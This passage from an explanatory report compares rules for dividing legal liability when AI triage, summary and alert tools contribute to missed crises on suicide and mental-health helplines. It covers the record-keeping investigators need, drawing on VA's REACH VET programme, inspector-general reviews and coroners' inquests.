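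In each case, suppose that the person survives with a serious injury that prompt help would probably have prevented. Real claimants often can't prove that it would have, and most of these rules wouldn't help them do so.

### The clinician answers, because AI is a tool

Bottomley and Thaldar (2023) explain in *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* that some scholars compare medical AI to a medical student. The student does part of the work, but the supervising doctor answers for any harm. Doctors who took advice from IBM's Watson, an early medical AI system, were likewise responsible for the final decision. Madeira and colleagues call this the deviance model.

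Donnelly's *First Do No Harm* (2022) defends a similar position under South African law. It says that a technology's limits are no reason to lower the professional standard, and that a doctor can be at fault for failing to apply their own mind to the software's advice.

The rule fits Case B reasonably well, because the counsellor had heard the plan and approved a record that omitted it. The next clinician may be at fault too, if a competent colleague would have asked about suicide. In Case C the counsellor is responsible if a competent counsellor would have acted on the alert. The service usually pays in both cases, but only after someone has shown that an individual was careless. None of these people can explain why the software left the plan out.

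The comparison with a student does not fit Case A, because no counsellor was supervising the queue. The man would need another ground for suing the service or the supplier.

Clinicians who carry all the risk may avoid the tool, and Lawton and colleagues expect many to switch it off. A mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) suggests that this avoidance can put useful pressure on suppliers. In the model, doctors with low liability overuse AI on patients from a disadvantaged group because they earn money by using it. With moderate liability, they underuse it. With high liability, the developer makes the tool equally accurate for both groups to keep doctors using it, and they overuse it again. Crisis volunteers can't apply the same pressure because they can't refuse the queue the service gives them.

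### Reasonable reliance shields the clinician

Under what Madeira and colleagues call the reliance model, a clinician who reasonably relies on a validated AI system is partly protected from liability. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) argues for a different rule, but its example also makes this one attractive. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows her department's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. She believes the system is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the symptoms, and she starts treatment. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. The doctor made the decision, but her employer gave her little time and told her to trust the system.

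Italy already has a similar rule for guidelines. According to *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2017 law shields a physician who harms a patient through lack of skill if they followed guidelines that fitted the case. The paper argues that the same reasoning probably does not extend to AI, because nobody can trace how an algorithm reaches its answer.

In Case B, the counsellor's protection would depend on what "validated" means. If the supplier had tested only whether its summaries read well, relying on them for suicide risk would be hard to call reasonable. If the clinic had checked hundreds of summaries against the conversations and found that they almost never left out a suicide plan, a counsellor with little time would have a better claim to the shield. The shield would remove the counsellor as a defendant without adding another, so the woman would have to sue the clinic or the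 supplier.

The shield is no use in Case A, where no clinician relied on anything. It doesn't help the counsellor in Case C either, because they went against the tool.

### A fund pays the injured person

Holm and colleagues favour a no-fault system, in which a fund compensates patients for unexpected harm without a lawsuit or a finding of fault. Patients don't have to work out whether to sue the hospital, the developer or both, and staff may find it easier to report mistakes and apologise. Madeira and colleagues call this the neutrality model.

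New Zealand's scheme dates from 1974 and covers all personal injury. Patients can't sue over a treatment injury, but they can claim compensation if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. Claims handlers collect the evidence and send a written decision, which the patient can appeal. General taxation and a levy on earners pay for the scheme. Between 1992 and 2005, patients also had to show medical error. Holm and colleagues report that the scheme's reforms gave more people access to compensation and raised its cost.

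A fund for crisis care would need different terms from this scheme, because a direct copy would exclude most people in a missed crisis. New Zealand's statute generally bars payment for suicide and wilfully self-inflicted injury, except where they result from a mental injury that the scheme covers. It also excludes an injury that results solely from a decision about allocating resources, which could rule out Case A if the man waited because the line had too few counsellors.

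Under such terms, the fund would pay in all three cases. But it could pay the woman in Case B without anyone finding out why the plan was missing. Holm and colleagues also limit their argument to AI that advises a professional, so it doesn't cover a tool that orders a queue by itself.

### The service answers for what happens in its name

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, which lawyers call enterprise liability. One of their reasons is that a medical AI system can perform very differently from one hospital to the next, and the hospital is well placed to adapt and monitor it. But if the developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs to do this, they propose that liability should shift to the developer.

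In crisis work, the service would answer in all three cases, and nobody would have to single out a volunteer. The service could still defend itself in Case A by showing that it had tested the tool properly and that no one had been careless. If it had asked the supplier how the tool handles unusual wording and the supplier had refused to say, the supplier would pay.

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) goes further and proposes treating the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer as one enterprise and holding them strictly liable, so the man in Case A could win without proving that anyone was careless. Sundholm (2025) would combine this kind of liability with more flexible regulation by the FDA. Either proposal would help an injured patient, but could also place a volunteer counsellor in a legal enterprise with a software company they had never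 dealt with.

The Veterans Crisis Line already comes close to the simpler version, because the federal government generally answers for its counsellors' negligence.

### Each party answers for what it could control

For psychiatry, Madeira and colleagues favour layered accountability, which divides responsibility according to who controlled the source of the risk and who could have prevented or reduced the harm. The supplier answers for design, testing, honest claims about performance and safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The service answers for choosing the tool, testing it locally, training staff and making sure someone acts on its alerts. The clinician answers for applying the output to the particular patient.

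The clinician's part comes with a proposed standard of care, which they call justified integration. It means using AI in clinical judgement for stated reasons, without accepting or rejecting its output as a matter of routine. Their eight practical requirements spread the work like this:

- The supplier and the service make sure that users know what the tool is for and where it performs badly.
- The service tests the tool on its own patients before routine use, and afterwards monitors errors, bias, complaints and any increase in coercion.
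- The clinician considers whether the patient resembles the people the tool was built for, checks the output against everything else they know, and records their reasons in high-stakes decisions.
- The service and the clinician tell patients about the AI when it matters to their consent or trust.

Although the standard is about clinical reasoning, the service has a part in more of its eight requirements (five) than the clinician (four) or the supplier (two).

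Madeira and colleagues use "human-in-reasoning" to refer to the clinician's reasoning, in contrast to a human in the loop, who may only click "approve". To make such reasoning possible, they want software to show how confident it is and to warn users when a case is unlike its training data. In Case A, if the tool had marked the man's message as unlike its training data, the line could have sent it straight to a person instead of to the back of the queue.

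Under the layered rule, the supplier and the service would therefore share responsibility for Case A, and no counsellor would answer for the wait. The supplier would bear more of the responsibility if it had known about the weakness and said nothing, and the service would bear more if it had never tested the tool on its own messages.

Case B resembles one of the paper's examples of mixed fault, in which documentation software subtly changes the tone of a patient's notes. In that example, the supplier had too few safeguards, the institution never audited the notes, and the clinician didn't verify an important record. The clinician's share of responsibility should be smaller if the clinic allowed no time for checking, since Madeira and colleagues say that tools affecting suicide risk require protected time for review.

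Case C depends on what the counsellor did before dismissing the alert. If they asked the texter again about suicide, got a convincing answer and noted why they disagreed with the alert, they met the standard even though they were wrong. If they dismissed the alert just to clear the screen, they did not meet it, but the service that gave them three chats would share the responsibility. So would a supplier whose alerts were nearly always false.

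Parts of the standard are hard to apply on anonymous lines. A counsellor who doesn't know a texter's age can't judge whether the texter resembles the people in the supplier's tests. Writing a reason for every decision would also take time that the other two texters need. Madeira and colleagues suggest short templates and checks on a sample of records to limit the paperwork, and would set lighter requirements for low-risk administrative tools.

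### Joint liability, safe harbours and insurance

Dividing responsibility doesn't settle who bears the loss when one party can't pay. Suppose a court awards the woman in Case B €400,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the supplier, which is bankrupt, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the counsellor. Under proportional liability, she loses the supplier's half and receives at most €200,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €400,000 from the clinic, which has to bear the supplier's share. Bottomley and Thaldar list both arrangements, and the choice between them could matter more to her than the percentages.

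They also describe a risk-sharing scheme that begins before any harm occurs. The developer would disclose the system's weaknesses, and the owner would disclose how and where it planned to use the system. After an injury, a court would consider those disclosures when dividing liability. In Case A, a supplier that had warned about unusual wording would owe less, and a service that had said its users were mostly teenagers would have given the supplier a reason to test for slang.

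Safe harbours would set minimum standards for each stage of a system's life, and a party that fell below them would be more likely to be liable. For example, a crisis line might have to read a random sample of unflagged messages every month. If the required sample were too small, such as 20 messages, the line could comply for years without finding a missed crisis.

Smith and Fotheringham, as described by Lawton and colleagues, want clinicians and software companies to pool their risk through insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk AI. *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation* notes that an operator could be the physician as well as the health organisation, so a clinician might have been liable without having done anything wrong. The European Commission's later proposal on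 AI liability required fault, but neither European proposal became law.

Insurers could also act as checkers by refusing to cover a triage tool until its supplier produced evidence that it worked. But Bottomley and Thaldar point out that no standards yet exist for assessing the risk and pricing the policies.

Bottomley and Thaldar are most hopeful about replacing lawsuits with reconciliation, an idea they developed with colleagues in 2022. A special body would investigate harm from medical AI, compensate patients and write guidelines based on what it learned. In Case A, it could obtain the tool's test results from the supplier, pay the man and tell other crisis lines about the problem. Bottomley and Thaldar admit that scholars have studied this idea much less than the liability rules.

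### The rules side by side

The table assumes a fund that covers self-harm and a service that can pay.

| Rule | Who pays in Case A | Who pays in Case B | Who pays in Case C | Who must explain | Who has reason to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers | Nobody under this rule | Counsellor, usually through the service | Counsellor, usually through the service | Counsellor; nobody in A | Counsellor and service; the supplier only if clinicians can refuse the tool |
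| Reliance shield | Nobody under this rule | Nobody under this rule, if the reliance was reasonable | Counsellor, usually through the service | Counsellor, on why they trusted or rejected the tool; nobody in A | Hardly anyone, unless the patient can sue the service or supplier |
| No-fault fund | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund, but only why it paid or refused | Hardly anyone, unless the fund can charge those at fault |
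| Service answers | Service, or a supplier that withheld information | Service, or a supplier that withheld information | Service | Service | Service, and a supplier with something to hide |
| Layered accountability | Supplier and service | Supplier, service and counsellor | Service, with the counsellor if they had time to consider the alert, and the supplier if most alerts were false | Each for its own part | Each for what it controls |

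The rules differ most on Case A. The two that focus on the clinician do not cover it, even though a tool that ranks a queue affects more people than any single counsellor does.

### Can everyone point at someone else?

Layered accountability, which holds each party responsible for its own part, looks best in the table, but it may not satisfy someone who wants one answer. The supplier can say that the service never tested the tool, the service can say that the counsellor approved the summary, and the counsellor can say that the shift was too full. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe how the use of AI in clinical decisions means that several people could each be held responsible, in causal, moral and legal terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* proposes a "seamless" model of collective responsibility to prevent liability from being spread so thinly.

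Clinicians and developers tend to favour shared responsibility. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most of them thought that no single person or body could be responsible. Patients looked to the health system or their own clinician to decide whether an algorithm was safe to use. But one developer wanted "some responsible party who's well informed" about how the tools were performing.

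Madeira and colleagues reply that layers don't dilute responsibility because they assign it to whoever had the most control. This is convincing if everyone's duties are written down before anything goes wrong. If the clinic's contract specifies who tests the summaries for missing plans, an investigator can ask that person for the results. Otherwise, the parties argue over who had control only after the injury, when each has a reason to understate its own.

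Joint liability answers the complaint more directly, because the injured person can collect from one party and leave the parties to settle their shares among themselves. But the party that pays may struggle to recover money from the others. Lawton and colleagues explain that in England, a clinician who has paid can claim a contribution from the software company, but must prove that the company was liable too, and the contract may rule the claim out. Product liability claims have been rare in Europe. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, cite a study that found only 547 litigated cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. The revised product liability rules may make such claims easier.

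### When agreeing with the AI is the safest choice

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show how a shield can encourage over-reliance. A doctor sees the advice of an AI system that gives no reasons, and either agrees or disagrees. Disagreeing with correct advice costs the doctor the full liability, L. Agreeing with wrong advice costs only a share of it, s, because the manufacturer bears the rest. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

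agreeing = (1 − p) × s × L

disagreeing = p × L

Let p be the probability that the system is right, and s the share of liability the doctor bears for agreeing with a mistake. Agreeing lowers the doctor's expected liability whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s). If the doctor bears half the liability, this is true of any system that is right more than a third of the time. If the doctor is completely shielded, it is true of almost any system.

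The clinician-answers rule does only a little better. With s equal to 1, agreeing with the AI is still the clinician's better option if the AI is right more than half the time, as any approved system presumably is. L also cancels out of the comparison, so heavier penalties wouldn't change the clinician's choice.

The model assumes the doctor cannot tell good advice from bad, whereas a counsellor can check by asking the texter another question. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which is a poor assumption for crises. Because crises are rare, a tool that never flagged anyone would almost always be right, and a clinician who followed the model's logic would always agree with it and miss everyone in danger.

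Wei and colleagues think software should explain its reasoning well enough for a doctor to judge it as they would a colleague's. The doctor would then be fully responsible for agreeing with a mistake they could have spotted. In a second version of the model, checking the advice is better than automatically agreeing with it if the doctor is diligent enough. If the system is right 70% of the time, the required diligence, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 0.5 with perfect explanations and about 0.81 with explanations half as good. Nobody has measured diligence or explanations on such a scale, so the numbers mean little by themselves. But it is plausible that with worse explanations, a counsellor has to be more careful for checking to be worth the effort. A misleading explanation could be worse than none, and Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

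A legislature could also write a better shield that protects counsellors who checked the output and recorded a reason, whether they followed the tool or overrode it. The careful counsellor in Case C would then have the same protection as one who agreed with the tool, and a counsellor who approved a summary without reading it would have none.

### Would a fund make services careless?

If a fund pays for every missed crisis, services lose one reason to prevent them. Bottomley and Thaldar add that in a fund paid for by everyone in the field, careful companies subsidise careless ones. A fund may weaken deterrence only modestly in crisis care, because lawsuits over suicide are so hard to win that they already deter little.

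Madeira and colleagues would keep some pressure on suppliers and services through regulators, audits and a right for the fund to recover money from those at fault. A fund could also charge higher contributions to services with worse records, as car insurers do, but this could penalise services that look for their mistakes. Suppose two crisis lines each miss ten crises a year. One reads samples of its unflagged messages and finds six of the misses, while the other doesn't look and hears about one. If the fund charges per reported miss, the careful line pays six times as much. It would be better to base the charge on whether a line looks for its misses and corrects them.

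### What small charities could lose

Holding the service liable could close some of the crisis lines people depend on. A charity with a budget of €500,000 couldn't survive an uninsured award of €600,000. Its texters would have to use another line with a longer queue, and no court would count the harm they suffered from waiting.

Insurance can turn that risk into a regular expense. If 30 small crisis lines insured themselves as a pool and faced one €600,000 claim among them in an average year, each would pay €20,000 a year plus administration. The charity would stay open but have €20,000 less to spend on counsellors. A funder who wants the service to carry the liability should therefore expect to pay for the insurance.

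Madeira and colleagues suggest that small services share expertise in buying tools, get regional help with testing them, or introduce them in stages. These measures would reduce both the number of claims and the cost of meeting them. Price and Cohen's condition would also help, because a small crisis line could pass the liability to the supplier if it asked for a tool's error rates and never got them. A charity that can't afford any of these measures can still run without a triage tool.

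### What anyone has adopted or tested

Legislators have most often left responsibility with the clinician, as in Italy and Illinois. New Zealand, Sweden and Denmark have no-fault compensation for medical injuries, but they did not design it for AI. The EU's AI Act resembles layered accountability because it gives suppliers and services separate duties, but the Act doesn't compensate anyone. Utah's defence for chatbot suppliers that file a safety policy is a small safe harbour. No country appears to have adopted a shield for clinicians who rely on AI, or the full layered model. Madeira and colleagues describe their proposals as normative, not as settled law.

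A company can accept liability before any law requires it to. Digital Diagnostics, an American firm, carries malpractice insurance for its software that detects diabetic eye disease, and takes responsibility for injuries that result from the software's use. No supplier of crisis triage tools is known to have made a similar offer.

Britain may be the next country to choose a rule. In September 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission on AI in healthcare, whose remit includes legal liability, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The commission's members agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI, according to the minutes of its second meeting. In 73% of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, respondents disagreed that the current regulatory framework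 was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The final recommendations, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, are advice to the government and don't change the law by themselves.

*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, warns against using a single formula to divide responsibility, because the parties' involvement varies from case to case. It proposes adjusting the division to how much human oversight a tool needs and how much harm it could do. By that reasoning, a country could sensibly use one rule for queues and another for summaries.

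Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules on counsellors. The evidence about how they would change behaviour comes from mathematical models, and Madeira and colleagues call for studies of the rules' effects on reliance, paperwork, coercion and patients. In a fairly cheap first experiment, researchers could give counsellors practice summaries, some of which omit a suicide plan, and tell half of them that they alone answer for the record and the other half that a shield protects them. Comparing how many omissions each group caught would provide better evidence than any of the models.

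## What must be recorded so that someone can answer?

Most rules for dividing responsibility work only if someone can find out who did what. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), that is sometimes impossible. Clinicians there write and summarise patient notes with two general-purpose chatbots that the department gives staff, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no way to identify afterwards which notes AI had helped to write. If a note left out a veteran's suicide plan, an investigator might never learn whether the clinician forgot it or the software omitted it.

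VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". But the department classes a separate AI scribe as high-impact and therefore tests and monitors it, though the scribe does much the same work as the chatbots.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it helps to settle |
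|---|---|
| The original message or conversation | Whether there was a sign of danger to miss |
| The tool's score, threshold and version | Whether the tool raised a flag, and whether another threshold would have changed that |
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the counsellor could have seen the flag |
| The draft or summary before and after editing | Whether the software or the human left something out |
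| The counsellor's action and reason | Whether they considered the output or just clicked past it |
| The rota for alerts | Who should have been reading them |

Suppose a clinic has these records of one evening:

- 21:02: A patient writes that he can't go on.
- 21:03: The triage tool gives his message a score of 0.07.
- 21:40: A counsellor opens her list of messages and answers several others.
- 23:15: She opens his message and phones him. He has already seriously injured himself.

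The clinic raised the tool's threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 that evening, but nobody recorded the time, and the remaining records don't show whether it was before or after 21:03. If the change came after 21:03, the tool flagged the message and the counsellor may have passed over a warning. If it came earlier, the tool didn't flag the message, and the people who raised the threshold have to defend their decision.

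Finding the time of the change might not be enough. If the tool did flag the message, the investigator also needs to know what was on the counsellor's screen at 21:40. She may have overlooked a flag at the top of the list, or the flag may never have loaded. If the supplier blames her and she blames the display, nobody can prove either of them wrong without a record of what the screen showed.

The software has to save these records for every conversation, because a service often doesn't hear about the harm. McCarthy writes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that VA facilities themselves report only about one in three suicides among veterans in the department's care. VA finds the others through death certificates. An anonymous text line can't do that because it may not know the texter's name.

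### Who does what in REACH VET

VA divides duties much more clearly in REACH VET, a programme that has used health records to predict suicide risk since 2017. Every month, its model flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. The programme had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The current version, REACH VET 2.0, came into use in June 2025.

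McCarthy sets out what happens after a flag:

1. A coordinator at the facility sees the veteran's name on a dashboard.
2. The coordinator finds the right clinician, tells them about the flag and records having done so.
3. The clinician reviews the veteran's care and considers changes, such as a new safety plan.
4. The clinician contacts the veteran and records the outcome.

If nobody phoned a flagged veteran, the record should show whether the coordinator failed to pass on the name or the clinician failed to act on it. In March 2017, clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged veterans and tried to contact 43%, and by September 2021 both figures had risen to 99%. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), some suicide prevention coordinators still said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't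 respond.

A crisis line could adapt this by naming, for each shift, who reads the alerts and who takes over when that person is busy. It would also need to name who may change the threshold, who checks samples of unflagged messages and who at the supplier must answer questions about the tool.

### The veterans REACH VET does not flag

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared flagged veterans with others just below the cut-off, and made the same comparison for a period before the programme existed. Flagged veterans had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The programme was associated with a drop of 5 percentage points in the share with a documented suicide attempt, or 2 points before adjusting for age and sex. It had no detectable effect on deaths,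 and McCarthy reports that a 2025 follow-up found none either.

One reason may be that the model misses nearly everyone who dies by suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, tested the original version on five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 patients and 179 patients died by suicide, only three or four of whom had been flagged. It missed 98.1% of deaths, and 85.5% of deaths and attempts combined. The limit on flags doesn't explain this, since 6,276 flags could have covered all 179 patients. Outreach may have prevented some deaths among the flagged veterans, though the researchers think this effect was minimal.

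Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped to refine the model, told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalised patients, would for the same effort find three times as many of those who die. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organisation, criticised the original model for giving extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women, and for ignoring military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Version 2.0 includes both and no longer uses race or ethnicity. It also uses 650 predictors, up from 61, and identifies cases better, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The 2018 miss rates may therefore not apply to it, and a clinician may find it harder to explain why it flagged a particular veteran.

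For most veterans who died in 2018, then, REACH VET would have left no record of a review or a phone call. An investigator would learn only that the score was below the cut-off, and perhaps not even that. Harris and his co-authors could not get the scores the model produced in 2018, so they recalculated them, and they warn that the results may differ somewhat from the originals. Small differences would hardly affect an average over six million patients, but they could change whether a patient near the cut-off appears to have been flagged.

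GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) describes REACH VET as a complement to other ways of finding veterans at risk. A clinician who took a low score or the absence of a flag as reassurance would be misusing the programme.

### Reviews that avoid blame

After a serious incident, a health service usually holds an internal review, often called a root cause analysis. The reviewers try to find out what made the mistake possible rather than whom to punish, in the hope that staff will speak openly.

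In 2021, a veteran died within an hour of texting the Veterans Crisis Line. The VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient's Suicide Following VCL Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023) examined how the line had assessed his risk, planned for his safety and documented the conversation. According to findings quoted by Fox News, the line had been texting with people in crisis for more than ten years without a process for keeping the messages. The root cause analysis was due within 45 days but did not take place until the inspector general became involved about 11 months later. A press report reposted by TreatNOW says a director advised the counsellor before an interview to "only answer the question asked – don't volunteer anything extra".

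That advice may be normal before a lawsuit, but it defeats the purpose of a safety review. AI was not central to the case, but a service that can't produce its own text messages has little chance of reconstructing what a triage tool did with them.

### Inquests

All suspected suicides in England and Wales go to an inquest (*Thematic analysis of Prevention of Future Death reports for suicide*, 2024). The coroner must establish who died, and how, when and where. If the evidence reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must also write to those with the power to reduce it (Carter's 2026 *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'* summarises both duties). Recipients have 56 days to reply. An inquest can't decide who is liable, but a family can use what emerges from it in a later claim.

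One such report, *Jessica Smithson* (Kearsley, 2025), describes a 27-year-old woman who texted a crisis service on the night she died in August 2024. Patient Safety Learning identifies the service as Shout, a British charity's text line. The coroner found from the messages that the service should have asked the police to locate her, but that doing so would not have averted her death. The first finding would support a claim of breach, but the second would probably defeat it on causation. The coroner could not have made either finding if the service had deleted the conversation.

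Kearsley was also concerned that charities that run text lines have no standard procedure for someone in immediate danger. Her report names no software. Refinery29 (2019) reported that Shout used an algorithm to move texts containing certain words to the front, but there is no public account of what role, if any, software had in this conversation.

An investigator may also need to know which records the next clinician used. In *Simon Moss* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), paramedics had recorded in detail why a man was at risk, including signs that his own account was unreliable. The later mental health assessment drew only on the triage referral. A clinician who sees only an AI summary could similarly miss signs of risk in the full conversation.

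Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026) expects coroners to ask who validated a tool, which clinicians relied on it and who can explain its output in court. The law firm advises health providers to preserve version histories, usage logs and risk assessments. A service that rents its software should check that the contract gives it access to all three.

### Has any published review named an AI tool?

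No published review of a missed crisis appears to name an AI triage, drafting or summary tool. The closest incident was in general medicine. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health, wrongly listed him as diabetic. NHS officials called it a one-off human error. Whoever approved the summary may have made such an error, but that doesn't explain why the software produced a false diagnosis.

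The absence of reviews is weak evidence that AI rarely contributes to harm. The VA inspector general searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no report that mentioned AI. The system had no category for AI, and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient without identifying the software's part. By April 2027, VA aims to add a category and train staff to report such incidents.

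England has a similar problem. HSSIB, the national safety investigator, says in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that routes for reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. Its investigation of AI scribes, due to report in summer 2027, will consider who is accountable for their safety. It covers adult hospital care, so crisis lines will have to work out which findings apply to them.

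Reports to suppliers and regulators matter because an incident at one service may also happen at others. If ten helplines use the same summary tool and each finds one summary that omits a suicide plan, each may treat the omission as a counsellor's mistake. If all ten reported it, the supplier could recognise a fault in the tool.

### When the same log becomes evidence

A service can learn from its logs, but a family can also use them as evidence in a lawsuit. US federal law protects some material that health providers prepare for safety reviews, but not the original patient records. A counsellor's frank account to reviewers might therefore stay confidential while a jury sees the log showing that she closed an alert after four seconds. Under Europe's new product liability rules, courts will be able to order suppliers to disclose evidence.

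This gives a service a reason to record less. But an incomplete record can remove the counsellor's best defence, which is proof of what she did and why. If a service destroys evidence when it should have expected a claim, courts may also assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. The service should copy the logs as soon as it learns of serious harm, before interviewing anyone, and keep staff discussion of the incident in a separate file.

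### The costs of keeping everything

Under the EU's AI Act, services will have to keep a high-risk tool's logs for at least six months. The revised Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to claim, counted from when they know of the damage, the defect and who made the product. A service that deletes its logs after six months could therefore comply with the AI Act but destroy the evidence needed for a claim under the Directive.

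The longer a service keeps conversations, the longer they are at risk of leaking. If one in 10,000 leads to an investigation, the service also stores 9,999 that nobody needs. Scores, times and version numbers are less sensitive, so a service could keep them longer. But an investigator can't judge whether a low score was reasonable without the conversation.

People also have reason to worry that a service will use their words for other purposes. Crisis Text Line shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit spin-off that made customer service software, and was to receive part of the profits. Neville recounts that it ended the arrangement after a public outcry in 2022. A rule that lets only incident investigators open old conversations would reassure texters more than a general promise of privacy. The rule wouldn't cover excerpts that a volunteer pastes into ChatGPT, which leave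 the service's control and may never appear in its logs.

Managers can also use logs to monitor staff. The timestamps that show a rushed check also show which counsellor takes the longest breaks or handles the fewest chats. If managers use them this way, counsellors may leave a summary open for two minutes without reading it, to make the check look thorough. VA's plan for its chatbots includes penalties for inappropriate use, which could discourage clinicians from reporting a mistake they made with one.

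Written reasons also take time. A counsellor who handles 30 flags a shift and spends two minutes explaining each decision would have an hour less for people in crisis. Restricting written reasons to high-stakes decisions, as Madeira and colleagues propose, would save little time on a crisis line, where nearly every flag concerns suicide risk. A line could instead ask for written reasons only when the counsellor overrides a high-risk flag, and let the counsellor record other decisions with a single click.

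### Telling callers about AI

People can't object to software they don't know about. Koko, a peer-support platform, caused an outcry when it used GPT-3 to rewrite messages to people who were seeking help and had not given informed consent. HSSIB's interim chief executive says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients must have clear information about how AI is used.

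But disclosure may drive some people away. Neville cites an Australian survey of the public and past users of the crisis service Lifeline. About half said that knowing the service used automated tools would put them off contacting it. Some of them may have imagined a machine answering, so we can't tell from the survey how many would be put off if software only sorted the queue. Someone in acute distress is also unlikely to read a long notice.

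A text line could say in its first automatic message that software helps decide who is answered first and that a trained person will reply. If counsellors use AI drafts, the line should disclose that too. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a message makes people stop texting, but a line could find out by introducing it and checking whether more texters leave than before.

The service should be just as open with families after a death. In the 2021 case, the VA Office of Inspector General found that the Veterans Crisis Line's leaders had failed to consider disclosure or address a relative's complaint. If software ranked the texter's message or wrote the summary, the service should tell the family, who otherwise won't know there is a log to ask for.
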